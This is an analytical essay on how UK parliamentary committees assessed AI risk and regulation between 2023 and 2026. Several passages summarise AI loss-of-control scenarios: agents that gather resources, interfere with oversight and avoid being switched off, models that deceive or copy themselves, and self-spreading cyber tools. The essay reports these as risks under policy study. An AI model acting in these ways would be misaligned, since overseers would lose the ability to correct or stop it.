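The committee's most prominent recommendation was for a "tightly-focussed AI Bill" in the parliamentary session opening with the King's Speech in November 2023, and its argument was mainly about timing. The Government already expected to legislate at some point to give regulators a duty to have due regard to the white paper's five principles. The new session would be the last before a general election, and the committee thought that if ministers didn't legislate then, a new law was unlikely before late 2025, nearly three years after the white paper. By then the European Union's AI Act might have become the global standard for companies, which the UK would find hard to displace.

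In its press release, the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee drew a comparison with the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU privacy law that other countries had found hard to depart from. Clark said ministers needed to "get on with it", according to PoliticsHome.

The science committee's case for a Bill would hold even if AI could not cause a catastrophe and the worst it could do was discriminate between job applicants. Rishi Sunak, then Prime Minister, had told the Liaison Committee, which consists of select committee chairs, that much could probably be done without legislation, starting with safety tests of the models. The science committee replied that a Bill would "help, not hinder" his ambition to make the UK a leader in AI governance. This was easier for ministers to accept because Sunak could have agreed without changing his mind about the danger.

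The Bill would also have done little to reduce the risk of extinction. The committee named only one measure for it, a duty on regulators to have due regard to the principles. Safety was one of those principles, but a regulator of medical devices or banks could have taken this duty seriously and still had no power over a company training a frontier model. The committee left room for "any further requirements that may emerge", so ministers or MPs could have added rules for frontier AI later. It also asked the Government to check whether any regulators needed new powers, and said a stronger central body might be necessary to coordinate them.

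The committee weakened its demand for a Bill before the election by asking the Government to confirm whether it would legislate "in the next Parliament", which would begin after the election. The committee probably meant "the next session".

To show the value of acting early, the committee compared two earlier technologies. Social media had spread for about 20 years before governments seriously tried to limit the harm, and the Online Safety Bill was still going through Parliament. Regulation of human embryology, which followed the Warnock Report of 1984, had gone better. The committee did not use the risk of extinction as a reason for haste, though it would have been a stronger one than either example because Parliament could not correct its mistake afterwards.

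The committee considered a pause in developing some kinds of AI, which several observers had proposed so that regulation could catch up, but was "unconvinced that such a pause is deliverable". It gave no reasons, and did not say whether a pause would be a good idea if countries could agree on one. It added that nobody could responsibly ignore AI leaders who said regulation was essential, though companies in a strong position sometimes use regulation to keep out competitors.

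For the coming summit, the committee made two recommendations that suit different dangers. It wanted the Government to invite as many countries as possible, so that they could develop a shared understanding of the challenges. Cohen's solution required this. The committee also wanted a separate forum for liberal democracies, to protect one another from "enemies of these values". Such a forum might help against hostile states and terrorists, but it would not protect members from an accident at a company in an allied country, and many of the leading AI developers were American.

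### A low probability, on the Government's word

Sunak called a general election on 22 May 2024, and the committee agreed its final report the next day. Parliament published it on 28 May. Five of the eleven members attended the meeting, all of them Conservatives. Stephen Metcalfe, who had called Cohen's scenario unrealistic, chaired it. Eight members, including three from Labour, had agreed the interim report. The minutes record no vote at either meeting, and the absent members may have been preparing for the election.

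This time the committee concluded that existential risk "may not be an immediate concern but it should not be ignored", and that policy should mainly address current issues. It said the Government's initial assessment of the risk as high-impact and low-probability "appears to be accurate".

The discussion leading up to this was better than the one in 2023. The committee separated loss of control from misuse, and took two versions of loss of control from a Government discussion paper. In one, people gradually hand over important decisions to AI until they find it difficult to take them back. In the other, AI systems try to increase their own influence. The committee also cited the interim version of the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, which countries had commissioned at Bletchley. It quoted a finding that some AI agents might gather resources, interfere with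 oversight and avoid being switched off because this helps them achieve the goals they have been given. That finding is close to the part of Cohen's argument that the committee had left out of its own interim report in 2023.

The final report also describes AISI's plans to test for systems that could copy themselves, deceive people and "create more powerful AI models". The last of these is a form of self-improvement. Nine months earlier, in paragraph 16 of its interim report, the committee had told readers not to think of AI as capable of self-improvement. The final report neither repeats nor withdraws that advice.

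None of this evidence supports calling the risk "low". The scientific report found "no consensus among experts" on how likely the worst outcomes were or when they might occur. That disagreement is a reason to be uncertain, but it does not make a low probability more plausible than a moderate one. The Government gave no figure or reasoning for its March 2023 assessment, and neither did the committee. "Low" could mean one chance in a million or one in twenty, which would justify very different policies.

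The committee may have meant that extinction was unlikely soon, since it also said the risk might not be immediate. But that is a separate claim from extinction being unlikely overall, because something can be very unlikely this year and fairly likely within 20 years. Governments may need most of that time to prepare.

The committee had also come to rely less on its own witnesses. The passage on existential risk in the final report has seven footnotes, none of which cites a hearing or a submission. Five cite Government publications, though two of those five cite the scientific report, which independent experts wrote. Of the other two, one cites *The Times* and one cites the committee's interim report. Between the two reports, the committee questioned nine more witnesses in public, all from regulators or the Government. It also visited companies and research institutions in the United States,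 but there is no transcript of those meetings. The committee was therefore judging the Government's assessment largely with material that the Government had provided.

The committee gave the job of assessing and responding to existential risk mainly to the national security services, with AISI's support, while regulators were to concentrate on "here-and-now impacts". This division makes sense because a regulator of broadcasting or banking cannot judge whether a model could help someone make a pathogen, and much of the relevant knowledge is secret. But the security services specialise in hostile people and states, and they work largely out of public view. Neither they nor AISI had the power to stop a company from releasing a dangerous model.

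### Compulsory tests for bias, voluntary tests for catastrophe

The committee's recommendations on present harms were much more specific. It wanted organisations to have to submit AI systems to independent testing before deploying them. Developers and deployers would publish statistics on bias, much as companies report gender pay gaps. The committee supported a new offence of creating sexually explicit deepfakes without consent. It also wanted regulators to fine online platforms that were slow to remove deepfakes intended to disrupt the election, and to hold their senior managers personally liable.

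The committee also wanted more money for regulators, and called the £10 million the Government had announced "clearly insufficient". It calculated that splitting the money equally among 14 regulators would give each one the equivalent of about 0.0085% of Microsoft's annual UK turnover.

Testing the most dangerous models before release would remain voluntary. The committee was worried that companies were not cooperating. *Politico* had reported in April 2024 that only Google DeepMind had given AISI access to a model before release, and that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had not yet done so. An MP asked the Secretary of State in the Commons which models AISI would test before release, and she did not confirm any. In May 2024 AISI published results for five models that were already available to the public.

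The committee wrote that a lack of access would, "if true", undermine AISI's mission. It asked the Government to list the models AISI had tested before release, summarise the findings, and disclose whether developers had made changes or refused to make them. It also asked ministers to name any company that had denied access and publish its reasons. This was the committee's most useful recommendation on frontier AI, because the answers would have shown whether the Bletchley agreement was working. Still, a company willing to accept bad publicity could have kept refusing access. The committee's proposals would have made independent testing compulsory for software a council used to screen job applicants, but not for a model that might help terrorists.

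*We must fundamentally change the way we think about Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's press release for its final report, does not mention existential risk. It describes the black box problem as the "overarching challenge". The committee had called this "perhaps the most far-reaching" challenge, since people cannot always find out why a model produced a particular answer. Its response was to accept that some models would remain unexplainable and to test their outputs more thoroughly.

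Testing a system's outputs works well for bias, because an examiner can give a recruitment system thousands of applications that differ only in the applicant's name and compare the results. It works less well if a model behaves differently when it has more power, as Cohen had warned. The committee did not discuss his alternative, restricting certain designs, in either report.

The committee's treatment of open models also changed. In 2023 it quoted Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, who warned that it would one day be "quite easy" to do great harm with openly available models. In 2024 it wrote that the question was whether the market was diverse and competitive enough to offer both open and closed models. It mentioned that the Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that works to remove child sexual abuse imagery from the internet, wanted more oversight of open models before release.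 But the committee made no recommendation about models too dangerous to release openly.

The committee weakened its call for legislation between 2023 and 2024. In August 2023 it had wanted a Bill within months. By May 2024 ministers had declined to introduce one and the session was ending, so the committee recommended that the next Government "stand ready" to legislate if existing powers and voluntary commitments proved insufficient. The report applied this recommendation to both current and potential future harms. In the press release, Clark put it more narrowly, saying that the next Government should be ready to act quickly if any regulator turned out to lack the legal powers it needed.

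The committee tried to stop "stand ready" from becoming an excuse for waiting indefinitely. It asked the Government to say what would trigger a decision to legislate, such as a model's performance in tests or the amount of computing power used to train it, and to report to Parliament every three months on whether AI had met those criteria. The committee set no comparable criteria for its own judgement about extinction. It said that countries should discuss the risk at international meetings such as the AI summits if it were "judged to have increased", but it did not say who would make that judgement or what evidence would be enough. In the same report, it doubted that a global system for governing AI was realistic or desirable.

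## How the Lords committee ranked risks by date and severity

The Lords communications committee ranked the dangers of AI by how much harm they might do and how soon, whereas the Commons science committee did not rank its twelve challenges. In its report of 2 February 2024, the Lords committee expected limited harms immediately, thought a catastrophe "not likely" within three years, and considered it "almost certain" that no existential risk would materialise in that time.

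### One technology and three years

The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee studied a narrower subject than the MPs had. It chose large language models as a "comparatively contained case study" of generative AI (AI that produces text, images or other media) and left out wider AI legislation. On its inquiry page, the committee said it would look one to three years ahead, because it wanted to identify what the UK should do in time to make a difference.

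The committee described the difficulty of acting neither too early nor too late as a "Goldilocks" problem. Parliament had acted too early in 1865, when it required someone to walk in front of each motor vehicle with a red flag. It had acted too late on seat belts, which date from 1885 but were not compulsory for drivers until 1983. A three-year plan guards better against acting too early than against acting too late, because a government can postpone dealing with a slow-growing danger in every three-year period.

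The committee expected AI to change considerably over those three years. The computing power used in training had grown by a factor of 55 million over the previous decade, and the research group Epoch estimated that a leading model might soon cost between $600 million and $3 billion to develop. The committee saw a "realistic possibility" of unexpected leaps in what models could do and thought AI might take over some of the work of building AI, but it considered a robot apocalypse implausible.

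To compare dangers, it borrowed the impact scale from the National Risk Register.

| Level | Economic damage | Deaths | Casualties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | £1 million or more | Up to 8 | Up to 17 |
| Limited | £10 million or more | Up to 40 | Up to 80 |
| Moderate | £100 million or more | Up to 200 | Up to 400 |
| Significant | £1 billion or more | Up to 1,000 | Up to 2,000 |
| Catastrophic | £10 billion or more | Over 1,000 | Over 2,000 |

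The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* explains that the officials who compile the register also score each risk's likelihood from 1 to 5, based on the percentage chance of a reasonable worst-case scenario. The committee described reasonable worst cases for the near-term security risks but gave no likelihood scores. It called its use of the scale approximate.

It also listed five ways a model might do harm. People might use it for something unsuitable, such as diagnosing patients without proper safeguards, and criminals might use it as a tool. It might malfunction. People might gradually rely on it too much, or they might lose control of a highly capable model that pursues its own objectives.

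### Near-term harms

The committee expected security risks over the next three years to come mainly from people committing familiar crimes more easily, not from anything "qualitatively new". It rated the likely impacts minor to moderate, meaning at most 200 deaths or hundreds of millions of pounds in damage.

Cyber attacks and terrorism fit this scale reasonably well. Chris Anley, chief scientist at the security company NCC Group, thought that language models made cyber attacks cheaper and easier but had not yet made much worse ones possible. The committee noted that even modest improvements in attacks could be expensive for badly prepared organisations. The WannaCry attack of 2017 hit 30% of NHS trusts and cost £92 million, which would count as limited damage. In the committee's worst case, AI-assisted attacks would infect more public services or infrastructure. Terrorists killed 93 people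 in England and Wales in the 18 years to March 2021, about five a year. The committee's worst case for terrorism was a rise in attacks directly attributable to propaganda or weapons instructions written by AI.

The scale works less well for child sexual abuse imagery and disinformation. The worst case for the imagery was so much illegal material that the police could not cope. For disinformation, it was interference that destroyed confidence in a national election and left a long dispute over who had won. Such a dispute could do lasting damage to a country without causing deaths or a loss measurable in pounds. Lyric Jain, who ran the counter-disinformation company Logically, told the committee that Russia's campaign against the 2016 US election had cost at least $10 million and that someone could now produce comparable material for $1,000.

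The committee did not put social harms on the scale. Models learn from data that reflects existing prejudice, so they may discriminate when employers use them to choose staff or banks use them to assess borrowers. They may also hold personal information that developers cannot easily remove. The committee admitted that it had separated social from security risks only for convenience, since a badly calibrated medical system could kill people. It cited as a warning the Post Office scandal, in which faulty accounting software led to the prosecution of hundreds of innocent people. It did not find mass unemployment plausible in the near future.

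The committee asked the Government to expand its work against the four security dangers and to publish a classification of AI risks and a risk register, with social harms included. It wrote that without an agreed framework it was "difficult to judge the magnitude of the issues and priorities". It had asked whether the Government was expanding its defences, but the Government declined to give details.

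### Catastrophe without warning signs

The committee described three plausible routes to a catastrophe.

- **Biological or chemical attack.** Researchers had found that language models could identify pathogens capable of causing a pandemic and offer help with obtaining them. An attacker would still need expertise, materials and probably a sophisticated laboratory.
- **Destructive cyber tools.** Developers or criminals might build models into systems that improve and copy themselves, move around the internet with little supervision and pay for what they need. The committee thought such systems did not yet exist, although researchers were making progress on the components.
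- **Infrastructure failure.** Operators might connect models to water, gas or electricity networks, or to military planning. A sudden failure could cut off supplies and be very hard to repair, because engineers could not see why the model had failed.

The infrastructure route needs no attacker, so a government that concentrated on criminals and hostile states would miss it.

The committee concluded that a catastrophe was "not likely within three years" but that nobody could rule it out. That conclusion refers to thousands of deaths *and* tens of billions of pounds in damage, whereas the committee's definition of a catastrophe joins the two with "and/or", so either is enough. A cyber attack that cost £15 billion and killed nobody would therefore count as a catastrophe, but the forecast does not clearly cover it. "Not likely" could also mean anything from just under an even chance to one in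 a million.

Dame Angela McLean, Vallance's successor as Government Chief Scientific Adviser, confirmed that an AI catastrophe, unlike a pandemic, had no agreed warning signs. The committee saw "no cause for panic" but called this an "intelligence blind spot". The lack of agreed signs is also a reason to trust the three-year forecast less, because without them, the fact that nobody has seen a catastrophe coming is only weak evidence that there won't be one.

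The committee therefore asked AISI to publish, "as an immediate priority", an assessment of the engineering routes to catastrophe and their warning signs, to be followed by plans to reduce the danger. It also wanted AISI to find ways to encourage developers to make systems safe by design, as Russell had urged. John McDermid, a professor of safety-critical systems at York, had told the committee that aviation engineers design software so that they can find faults quickly. After a failure in British air traffic control in 2014, they found the bug within 45 minutes. He did not think anyone could yet analyse a language model in that way.

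The committee discussed open-weight models under the heading "uncontrollable proliferation". Developers could already train some downloadable models in six hours for a few hundred dollars, and there was no central register for tracing a model after its release. The committee considered the security risk credible but thought a complete ban would be "disproportionate and likely ineffective". It also pointed out that hackers, spies or disgruntled employees might leak closed models.

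The committee asked AISI to develop ways of tracking released models, set standards for documenting them, and review whether some types were too dangerous to publish. The review was the most important of these because tracking a dangerous model may help the authorities find the people using it, but cannot retrieve the copies they already have.

### Existential risk and paragraph 154

In the committee's basic scenario for existential risk, governments and companies build "hyper intelligent AI" into important systems to gain political, economic or military advantage. They then lose control of it, either gradually or because it pursues goals that conflict with human welfare. For scale, the committee cited estimates of two to five billion deaths from a nuclear war between superpowers and more than seven billion from a biological extinction event.

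The committee wrote that no existing system could cause an existential catastrophe and that experts disagreed about how likely one was in the long term. It cited Blunsom, who doubted that there was a strong existential risk, and Russell, who was unsure how long researchers would need to develop the missing abilities. Some surveys of people in the industry gave a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2035, while other respondents thought it unlikely. Researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute said the models' current abilities were "meaningfully different" from those that an existential threat would require.

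From this evidence, the committee concluded in paragraph 154 that there was a "non-zero likelihood (remote chance)" of existential risk materialising. It also concluded that this was "almost certain" not to happen within three years and seemed "highly likely" not to happen within a decade.

These phrases closely match a scale that British intelligence analysts use to keep the meaning of such terms consistent. The UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) gives the percentages for each term, and the officials who compile the National Risk Register use the same scale for malicious attacks. The committee did not mention the scale in its risk chapter or define its terms. If the committee meant them in the official sense, the figures would be as follows.

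| Period | Committee's wording | Official range for the phrase | Implied chance that it happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ever | "Remote chance" that it happens | Above 0% to about 5% | Up to about 5% |
| Within three years | "Almost certain" that it does not | About 95% to just under 100% | Up to about 5% |
| Within ten years | "Highly likely" that it does not | About 80% to 90% | About 10% to 20% |

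The figures contradict each other, because the chance that something ever happens cannot be lower than the chance that it happens in the next ten years. The committee probably just wanted to sound less certain about ten years than about three, but the next step down from "almost certain" on the official scale is large. A reader who took the words in their official sense would conclude that the chance of an existential disaster by 2034 was at least one in ten, and would not think the danger had received too much attention.

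If the committee used the words in their everyday sense, its conclusions are consistent but much less informative, because "highly likely" could mean 85% or 99.9%. The survey evidence would not resolve this, since human-level AI might arrive without posing an existential threat.

The committee's evidence does not support the strongest statement in its executive summary, that concerns about existential risk "are exaggerated". In the report's passage on existential risk, the committee called the threat "highly disputed" and hoped that concern would decline as people understood the technology better, but it did not use the word "exaggerated". Whether a concern is exaggerated depends on what the person believes. By the committee's judgement, expecting extinction within three years was an exaggeration, but fearing a 3% chance of it this century was not.

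A small probability can matter when the loss is so large. A one in 10,000 chance of killing all of the UK's roughly 68 million people amounts on average to 6,800 deaths, well above the committee's threshold for a catastrophe. Such averages can mislead when nobody can estimate the probability, because people can justify almost any policy by imagining a tiny chance of an enormous disaster. That objection would have been a better reason for the committee to give existential risk a low priority than the length of its inquiry.

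### Had policy become too narrow?

In the chapter before its risk assessment, the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee criticised the Government for shifting its priorities too far towards "a narrow view of high-stakes AI safety". This became one of the report's main messages. SCL, an association of technology lawyers, put it at the start of its summary, *House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee publishes report about LLMs* (2024).

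As evidence, the committee traced the change in policy through 2023. In April ministers gave a new taskforce £100 million to build up British AI and encourage people to adopt safe models. In September they renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce, to emphasise its work on risk. Between July and September they disbanded the AI Council and the advisory board of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, both of which had advised on making good use of AI. The taskforce became AISI in November, and its work on public sector adoption stayed in DSIT.

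Regulators were still waiting for the central support that the white paper had promised them. When the committee questioned some of them in November, they did not seem to know what form it would take. The Government later said the teams providing it had 23 staff. The Equality and Human Rights Commission, which could expect many complaints about biased AI, had no specialists in AI governance.

McLean said that the Government's work was still balanced, whatever ministers emphasised in public, and its spending partly supports her claim. In 2023 ministers announced £1.4 billion for advanced computing, compared with the £400 million or so they planned to give AISI by the end of the decade, but a project on fairness in AI received £400,000. The committee's complaint is therefore more convincing about regulators and discrimination than about economic growth.

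The forecasts in paragraph 154 add little to this argument. Leaving regulators without support would be a mistake even if extinction were likely. A low risk over three years also doesn't show that work on it is premature, because that depends on how long preparation takes. If researchers need ten years to learn how to control very capable systems, they have to start while the danger still looks remote.

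AISI was also testing models for the biological and cyber dangers that the committee regarded as more pressing, and the committee did not want it to do less of this. It asked the institute to map routes to catastrophe, find warning signs, track open models, develop safety tests and study social harms, and it wanted ethicists and social scientists among its advisers. Its advice was broadly that the Government should do more about other problems, not that it was doing too much about safety. But the committee also asked ministers to "recalibrate" their rhetoric and attention, and giving more attention to growth would usually leave them less for other issues.

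### Compulsory tests and powers of recall

The committee was tougher on dangerous models than its remarks about extinction might suggest. It thought it "naïve" to rely on voluntary agreements in the long term and recommended compulsory safety tests for "high-risk high-impact" models. Companies would have to share the results with the Government, which would also have the power to:

- make a developer comply with safety recommendations;
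- suspend the release of a model;
- order a developer to recall one;
- order websites to take one down if it posed a credible threat to public safety.

Nearly four months later, the Commons science committee still left the testing of frontier models to voluntary agreement. The Lords committee's proposals would have done more to prevent an existential catastrophe, even though it had called the risk exaggerated.

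The committee gave several reasons for distrusting AI companies' promises. The leaders who make them can lose their jobs, as happened in November 2023, when OpenAI dismissed its chief executive and reinstated him within a week. The UK had no agreement with Chinese companies, which were likely to build highly capable models of their own. It was also unclear who could stop a company that released a very dangerous model. Some bodies, such as the Health and Safety Executive, could remove dangerous products from sale, but none had powers designed for a technology with so many uses.

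The committee left AISI to decide which models would need testing, in consultation with industry, regulators and civil society. Officials might select models by size, cost, computing power or ability. The committee thought ability was probably the best guide but the hardest to measure, and recommended a combination of measures that could change with the technology. It insisted that the tests should not keep new competitors out of the market, especially developers of open models.

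The committee also advised against extensive legislation solely for language models, because the technology was too new and a law might stifle innovation. This is hard to reconcile with its proposals on testing. Ministers could hardly order recalls without a new law, since the committee had found no existing body with suitable powers. A short Act on testing might have satisfied both recommendations, but the committee did not explicitly propose one.

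### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture occurs when companies shape the rules meant to govern them. The committee thought the risk was "real and growing". Companies might lobby for favourable rules, or officials with little technical knowledge might depend on a few industry experts and adopt their views. This could lead to rules that only large companies can afford to follow.

The committee connected regulatory capture with safety because several witnesses feared that the leading developers would use talk of disaster to obtain strict rules that kept out their competitors. The more usual worry is that powerful companies will weaken regulation. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in technology companies and so had an interest in looser rules, warned of a "government-protected cartel" based on "speculative claims of AI risk". The committee acknowledged elsewhere that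 organisations might gain from either emphasising or playing down the risks, but in this chapter it mostly discussed those that emphasised them.

The committee also quoted the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, on the danger that big companies would distract policymakers with "far-off, improbable risks". Baroness Stowell used almost the same words when she launched the report, saying that the UK should not miss opportunities "out of caution for far-off and improbable risks", according to Silicon UK's *Lords*. But the institute was making an argument about companies' motives, while Stowell was describing the risks themselves, which may be real even if companies exaggerate them for profit.

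The committee's remedies would be useful whatever one thinks of existential risk. It wanted officials to measure how new rules would affect competition, invite outside criticism of their policies, improve their technical knowledge and consult publicly on proposed standards. These measures would also help officials resist companies that wanted weak rules. The minister, Viscount Camrose, had not suggested that DSIT would introduce such stronger safeguards.

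The committee was also concerned about conflicts of interest, and gave the example of Hogarth, the chair of AISI, who had invested extensively in AI companies. DSIT said he had agreed to sell his personal holdings in companies that built the most general models or safety tools for them. The committee found no suggestion that his investments had influenced his appointment or the change in policy, but it criticised the lack of public information and of a deadline for confirming that he had sold the holdings. It recommended that people in such positions publicly confirm within six months of their appointment that they have done what they agreed to do.

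After the Government replied, Stowell wrote to ministers on 2 May 2024 to press for more action on copyright and market competition, according to UK Parliament's *Lords Communications Committee publishes government response to Large Language Model report*.

### Seven paragraphs out of 259

When the Lords debated the report on 21 November 2024, most speakers focused on copyright, computing power and economic growth. Lord Strasburger, a Liberal Democrat who had not been on the committee, spoke mainly about extinction. Hansard records that he thought tight international regulation might reduce the misuse of AI, though he did not know how to stop people in countries without such regulation. He was more worried that people might lose control of the technology, and saw no obvious answer.

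He said the committee had given existential risk seven of its 259 paragraphs, which suggested to him that it had not taken the subject very seriously. He found a three-year forecast "not very reassuring" for anyone who hoped to live longer than that. He also would not rely on the committee's hope that concern would decline. He had once asked Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google to speak freely about the dangers of AI, whether there was any good news. Hinton replied, "It's a good time to be 76".

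Strasburger's count is correct, and the committee gave copyright 32 paragraphs, more than four times as many as existential risk. But paragraph counts are a crude measure of how seriously a committee takes a subject. The recommendations on warning signs, compulsory tests and the power to suspend a release appear elsewhere in the report, and all could help prevent a loss of control. The Commons science committee gave existential risk the same number of paragraphs in a report half as long and made no specific recommendation about it.

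He also left out the committee's forecast that existential risk was highly unlikely to materialise within a decade, which partly addresses his complaint about the short horizon. But "highly unlikely" on the official scale implies a chance of at least 10%, so he could have used the forecast to strengthen his case.

Six peers who had served on the committee during the inquiry spoke in the debate. Four of them spoke before Strasburger, so they were not replying to him, but two of these, Stowell and Baroness Wheatcroft, showed why the committee had written as it did. Stowell called for better warning signs of catastrophe, particularly as AI systems became able to direct themselves. But she also said that "we cannot afford to let fear dominate the conversation", and that the greatest danger was failing to seize the opportunities. Taken literally, this ranks slower economic growth as a greater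 danger than any disaster in her committee's report. Wheatcroft also warned against "a climate of fear". Baroness Healy repeated the committee's finding that AI would mainly make existing crimes easier, and Baroness Featherstone spoke only about copyright.

Lord Kamall, speaking immediately after Strasburger, said that much of what people call artificial intelligence "is not yet intelligent", and that witnesses had thought a catastrophe unlikely in the next few years but not impossible. He credited Strasburger with raising the risk of catastrophe, which he defined as about 1,000 deaths in the UK. But Strasburger's main concern was the end of humanity. The weaknesses of AI in 2024 also do not establish the limits of later systems.

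Lord Griffiths welcomed Strasburger's speech. He recalled that Michael Wooldridge, the committee's specialist adviser, had urged members at the outset to look at the subject positively and not dwell on the negatives. Griffiths had expressed "a dissentient view". He told peers about Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who left the Manhattan Project once Germany had stopped trying to build an atomic bomb, and who spent decades warning about nuclear weapons. Griffiths wanted to hear similar warnings from the people developing AI.

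Griffiths's account suggests that the committee's optimism came partly from advice it received before it heard most of its witnesses. This is one member's recollection, and Wooldridge had acknowledged that there were negatives. Griffiths did not say he had opposed any of the report's wording.

Lord Knight, who had joined the committee after it finished the inquiry, accepted more of both arguments than anyone else. He agreed that the previous Government had taken too narrow a view of safety and that ministers should offer a more positive vision. He also said that AI could pose an extinction risk, and that catastrophe was not imminent but needed "a regulatory response". Ministers could act on both views by paying for skills and regulators while restricting the most dangerous models.

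Strasburger had a good argument for acting before the danger is close, because nobody gets a second chance after extinction. He compared precautions to fire insurance, an idea he took from the astronomer Lord Rees. But a householder knows roughly how often houses burn down and what a policy costs, whereas Strasburger gave no estimate of the risk and proposed no particular measure against a loss of control. The committee had proposed several, and its tests and warning signs would have been a sensible start. But it gave people less reason to support them by saying in its summary that their concerns were exaggerated.

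## Why the human rights and business committees called for new law in 2026

In May 2024 the Commons science committee asked the next Government only to "stand ready" to legislate on AI. In 2026 two other committees wanted ministers to legislate. The human rights committee, which reported on 14 September, was mainly concerned that AI systems already treat some people unfairly and that those people cannot find out why. The business committee, which reported on 18 November, was more worried about systems so capable that their developers might lose control of them. Both concluded that a public body should be able to keep a dangerous system off the market.

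### Discrimination, privacy and the missing remedy

The Joint Committee on Human Rights concentrated on the rights to equality, to privacy, and to an effective remedy for harm. Its examples were of AI already in use. People use it to create sexualised deepfakes of women and girls. Some systems profile prisoners in ways that disproportionately affect Black and minority ethnic people, while others flag workers for disciplinary action without reasonable cause or scan faces in public places without consent.

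The law already forbids a good deal of discrimination and intrusion, but the committee argued that AI makes such law harder to use. A worker whose manager disciplines her unfairly can normally ask for the reason, dispute it and go to a tribunal. If software flagged her, she may never find out. If she does, her employer may be unable to explain the result because the system is a "black box". She also has to work out whether the employer, the software supplier or the developer of the underlying model was at fault. And an employer can run the same faulty system on thousands of workers in minutes, so it can harm far more people than one bad manager could.

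In *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), the press release for its report, the Joint Committee on Human Rights said that UK laws that could apply to AI mostly take effect when an organisation deploys a system. They therefore place responsibility on the system's users rather than its designers. For example, a council that licenses a model cannot inspect the training data, but the developer can. If the law punishes only the council, the company best able to fix a fault in the model has little reason to do so.

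Several witnesses blamed Government policy. Privacy International (2025), a campaign group, wrote that it had never seen a technology "deployed in the UK with this level of abandon", and that ministers had missed opportunities for nearly a decade to give the use of AI tools a legal basis. Other witnesses warned that light regulation would fail to deal with harms that spread so easily and might leave more people disenfranchised, according to Computer Weekly's *UK's 'deregulatory' AI approach won't protect human rights*. Computer Weekly also reported that Silkie Carlo, director of the civil liberties group Big Brother Watch, called the Government's outlook "very optimistic and commercial-focused". Privacy campaigners could be expected to want more regulation, but the claim that a legal basis is missing can be checked against existing statutes.

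This part of the case does not depend on any forecast. Someone who thought superintelligence impossible could accept all of it.

### One Bill and one regulator

The committee ended its report with 59 numbered findings, 20 of them formal recommendations, according to Rijo (2026), in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers on AI law*. Its main demand was an AI Bill. It reminded ministers that in July 2024 they had promised to seek legislation on the developers of "the most powerful artificial intelligence models". But the committee wanted a much broader law, because rules for the most powerful models alone would not cover the fairly simple software that can profile a prisoner or flag a worker.

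The Bill would impose stricter rules on riskier systems. Software for planning social events, shopping or simple administration would face light requirements. Systems that posed a high risk to human rights would need approval before anyone could supply or use them. Parliament would ban some uses outright, such as subliminal techniques, inferring people's emotions, and inappropriate profiling or use of biometric data (physical characteristics that identify a person, such as a face). A public consultation would settle the exact list. The committee said UK law had no equivalent bans.

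Everyone who designed, developed or deployed a high-risk system would have a duty of due diligence, requiring them to take the steps necessary to prevent an unacceptable risk to human rights. How much they had to do would depend on their role and the seriousness of the risk. The committee suggested the EU's AI Act as a starting point. Organisations would also have to say when they were using AI that significantly affected people, and what it was for.

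The committee did not accept that the "mere presence" of a person in an automated process was a sufficient safeguard. This is sensible, because an official who approves hundreds of recommendations a day has little time to check each one.

The Act would set out broad principles and leave the detail to codes of practice, because a regulator can update a code faster than Parliament can amend an Act. The drawback is that MPs and peers would have less influence over the rules companies follow day to day.

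The Joint Committee on Human Rights proposed a single independent regulator that would hear concerns about AI, monitor its harms, issue codes and punish companies that broke the rules. The 2023 white paper had left AI to existing regulators. The committee argued that no single body coordinated their work, which left gaps where people could suffer harm and get no redress. General-purpose models support this argument because they cut across regulators' remits. But the committee also discussed existing regulators' resources and technical expertise among the problems with current protections, and a new regulator would have to compete with them, AISI and the AI companies for the same specialists.

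The committee also pointed out that regulators could not test AI systems before release or block a release they considered unacceptable, and that AISI had no statutory power. Two months later, the business committee made both points among its main complaints, though it had very different systems in mind.

### What became of the superintelligence evidence

At its December 2025 hearing, the Joint Committee on Human Rights introduced Yampolskiy with the physicist Stephen Hawking's warning that AI might redesign itself at an ever faster rate and that humans would be unable to compete. Yampolskiy then asked for a ban on developing general superintelligence that nobody could control.

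The committee made a very similar recommendation, to prohibit the "development and provision" of very powerful AI systems, such as AGI and superintelligence, that risk causing widespread and very serious harm. As Rijo quotes the passage, such harm includes the "capacity to evade effective human control". Neither the Commons science committee nor the Lords communications committee had asked for a ban on developing any kind of frontier model.

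A reader could easily miss what the report says about superintelligence. In its summary, the committee says the Government should ban the "most dangerous uses of AI", but developing a superintelligence is not a use. The press release gives subliminal techniques, profiling and biometric data as examples of possible bans but does not mention superintelligence. No heading in the table of contents mentions it either, and the section on prohibitions is about a page long.

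The wording does not make clear whether the ban would cover all AGI or only systems that risk very serious harm. A ban on all AGI would assume, as Yampolskiy believes, that every such system carries that risk. Under a narrower ban, a company could argue that its own AGI was controllable, and the ban's effect would depend largely on who had the burden of proof. Combined with the committee's requirement for prior approval, the narrower ban would resemble Russell's proposal to the Lords.

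The committee justified the ban by the "very serious human rights risks" and did not rely on an estimate of how likely they were, which no witness could reliably have given. The right to life is the most obvious one at stake, because all the others depend on it. But every powerful technology carries some risk of serious harm, so a ban on systems that "risk" it must specify how much risk is too much. Regulators would also need a way to apply that threshold during training, because a developer may not know what a model can do until the model is built.

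Lord Alton, a crossbench (non-party) peer, chaired the meeting at which the committee agreed the report, and ten of the committee's twelve members attended. Sobel, who was chair by the time of publication, also sponsors a separate bill to ban superintelligence. More than 70 MPs and peers had asked the Prime Minister to support that bill (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*).

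### "Faster than our ability to manage its risks"

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's central claim, in paragraph 2 of its report, was that frontier AI "is advancing faster" than the ability to manage it. The committee was less certain in paragraph 4, where it wrote that the risks "may outpace" people's ability to understand, monitor and reduce them.

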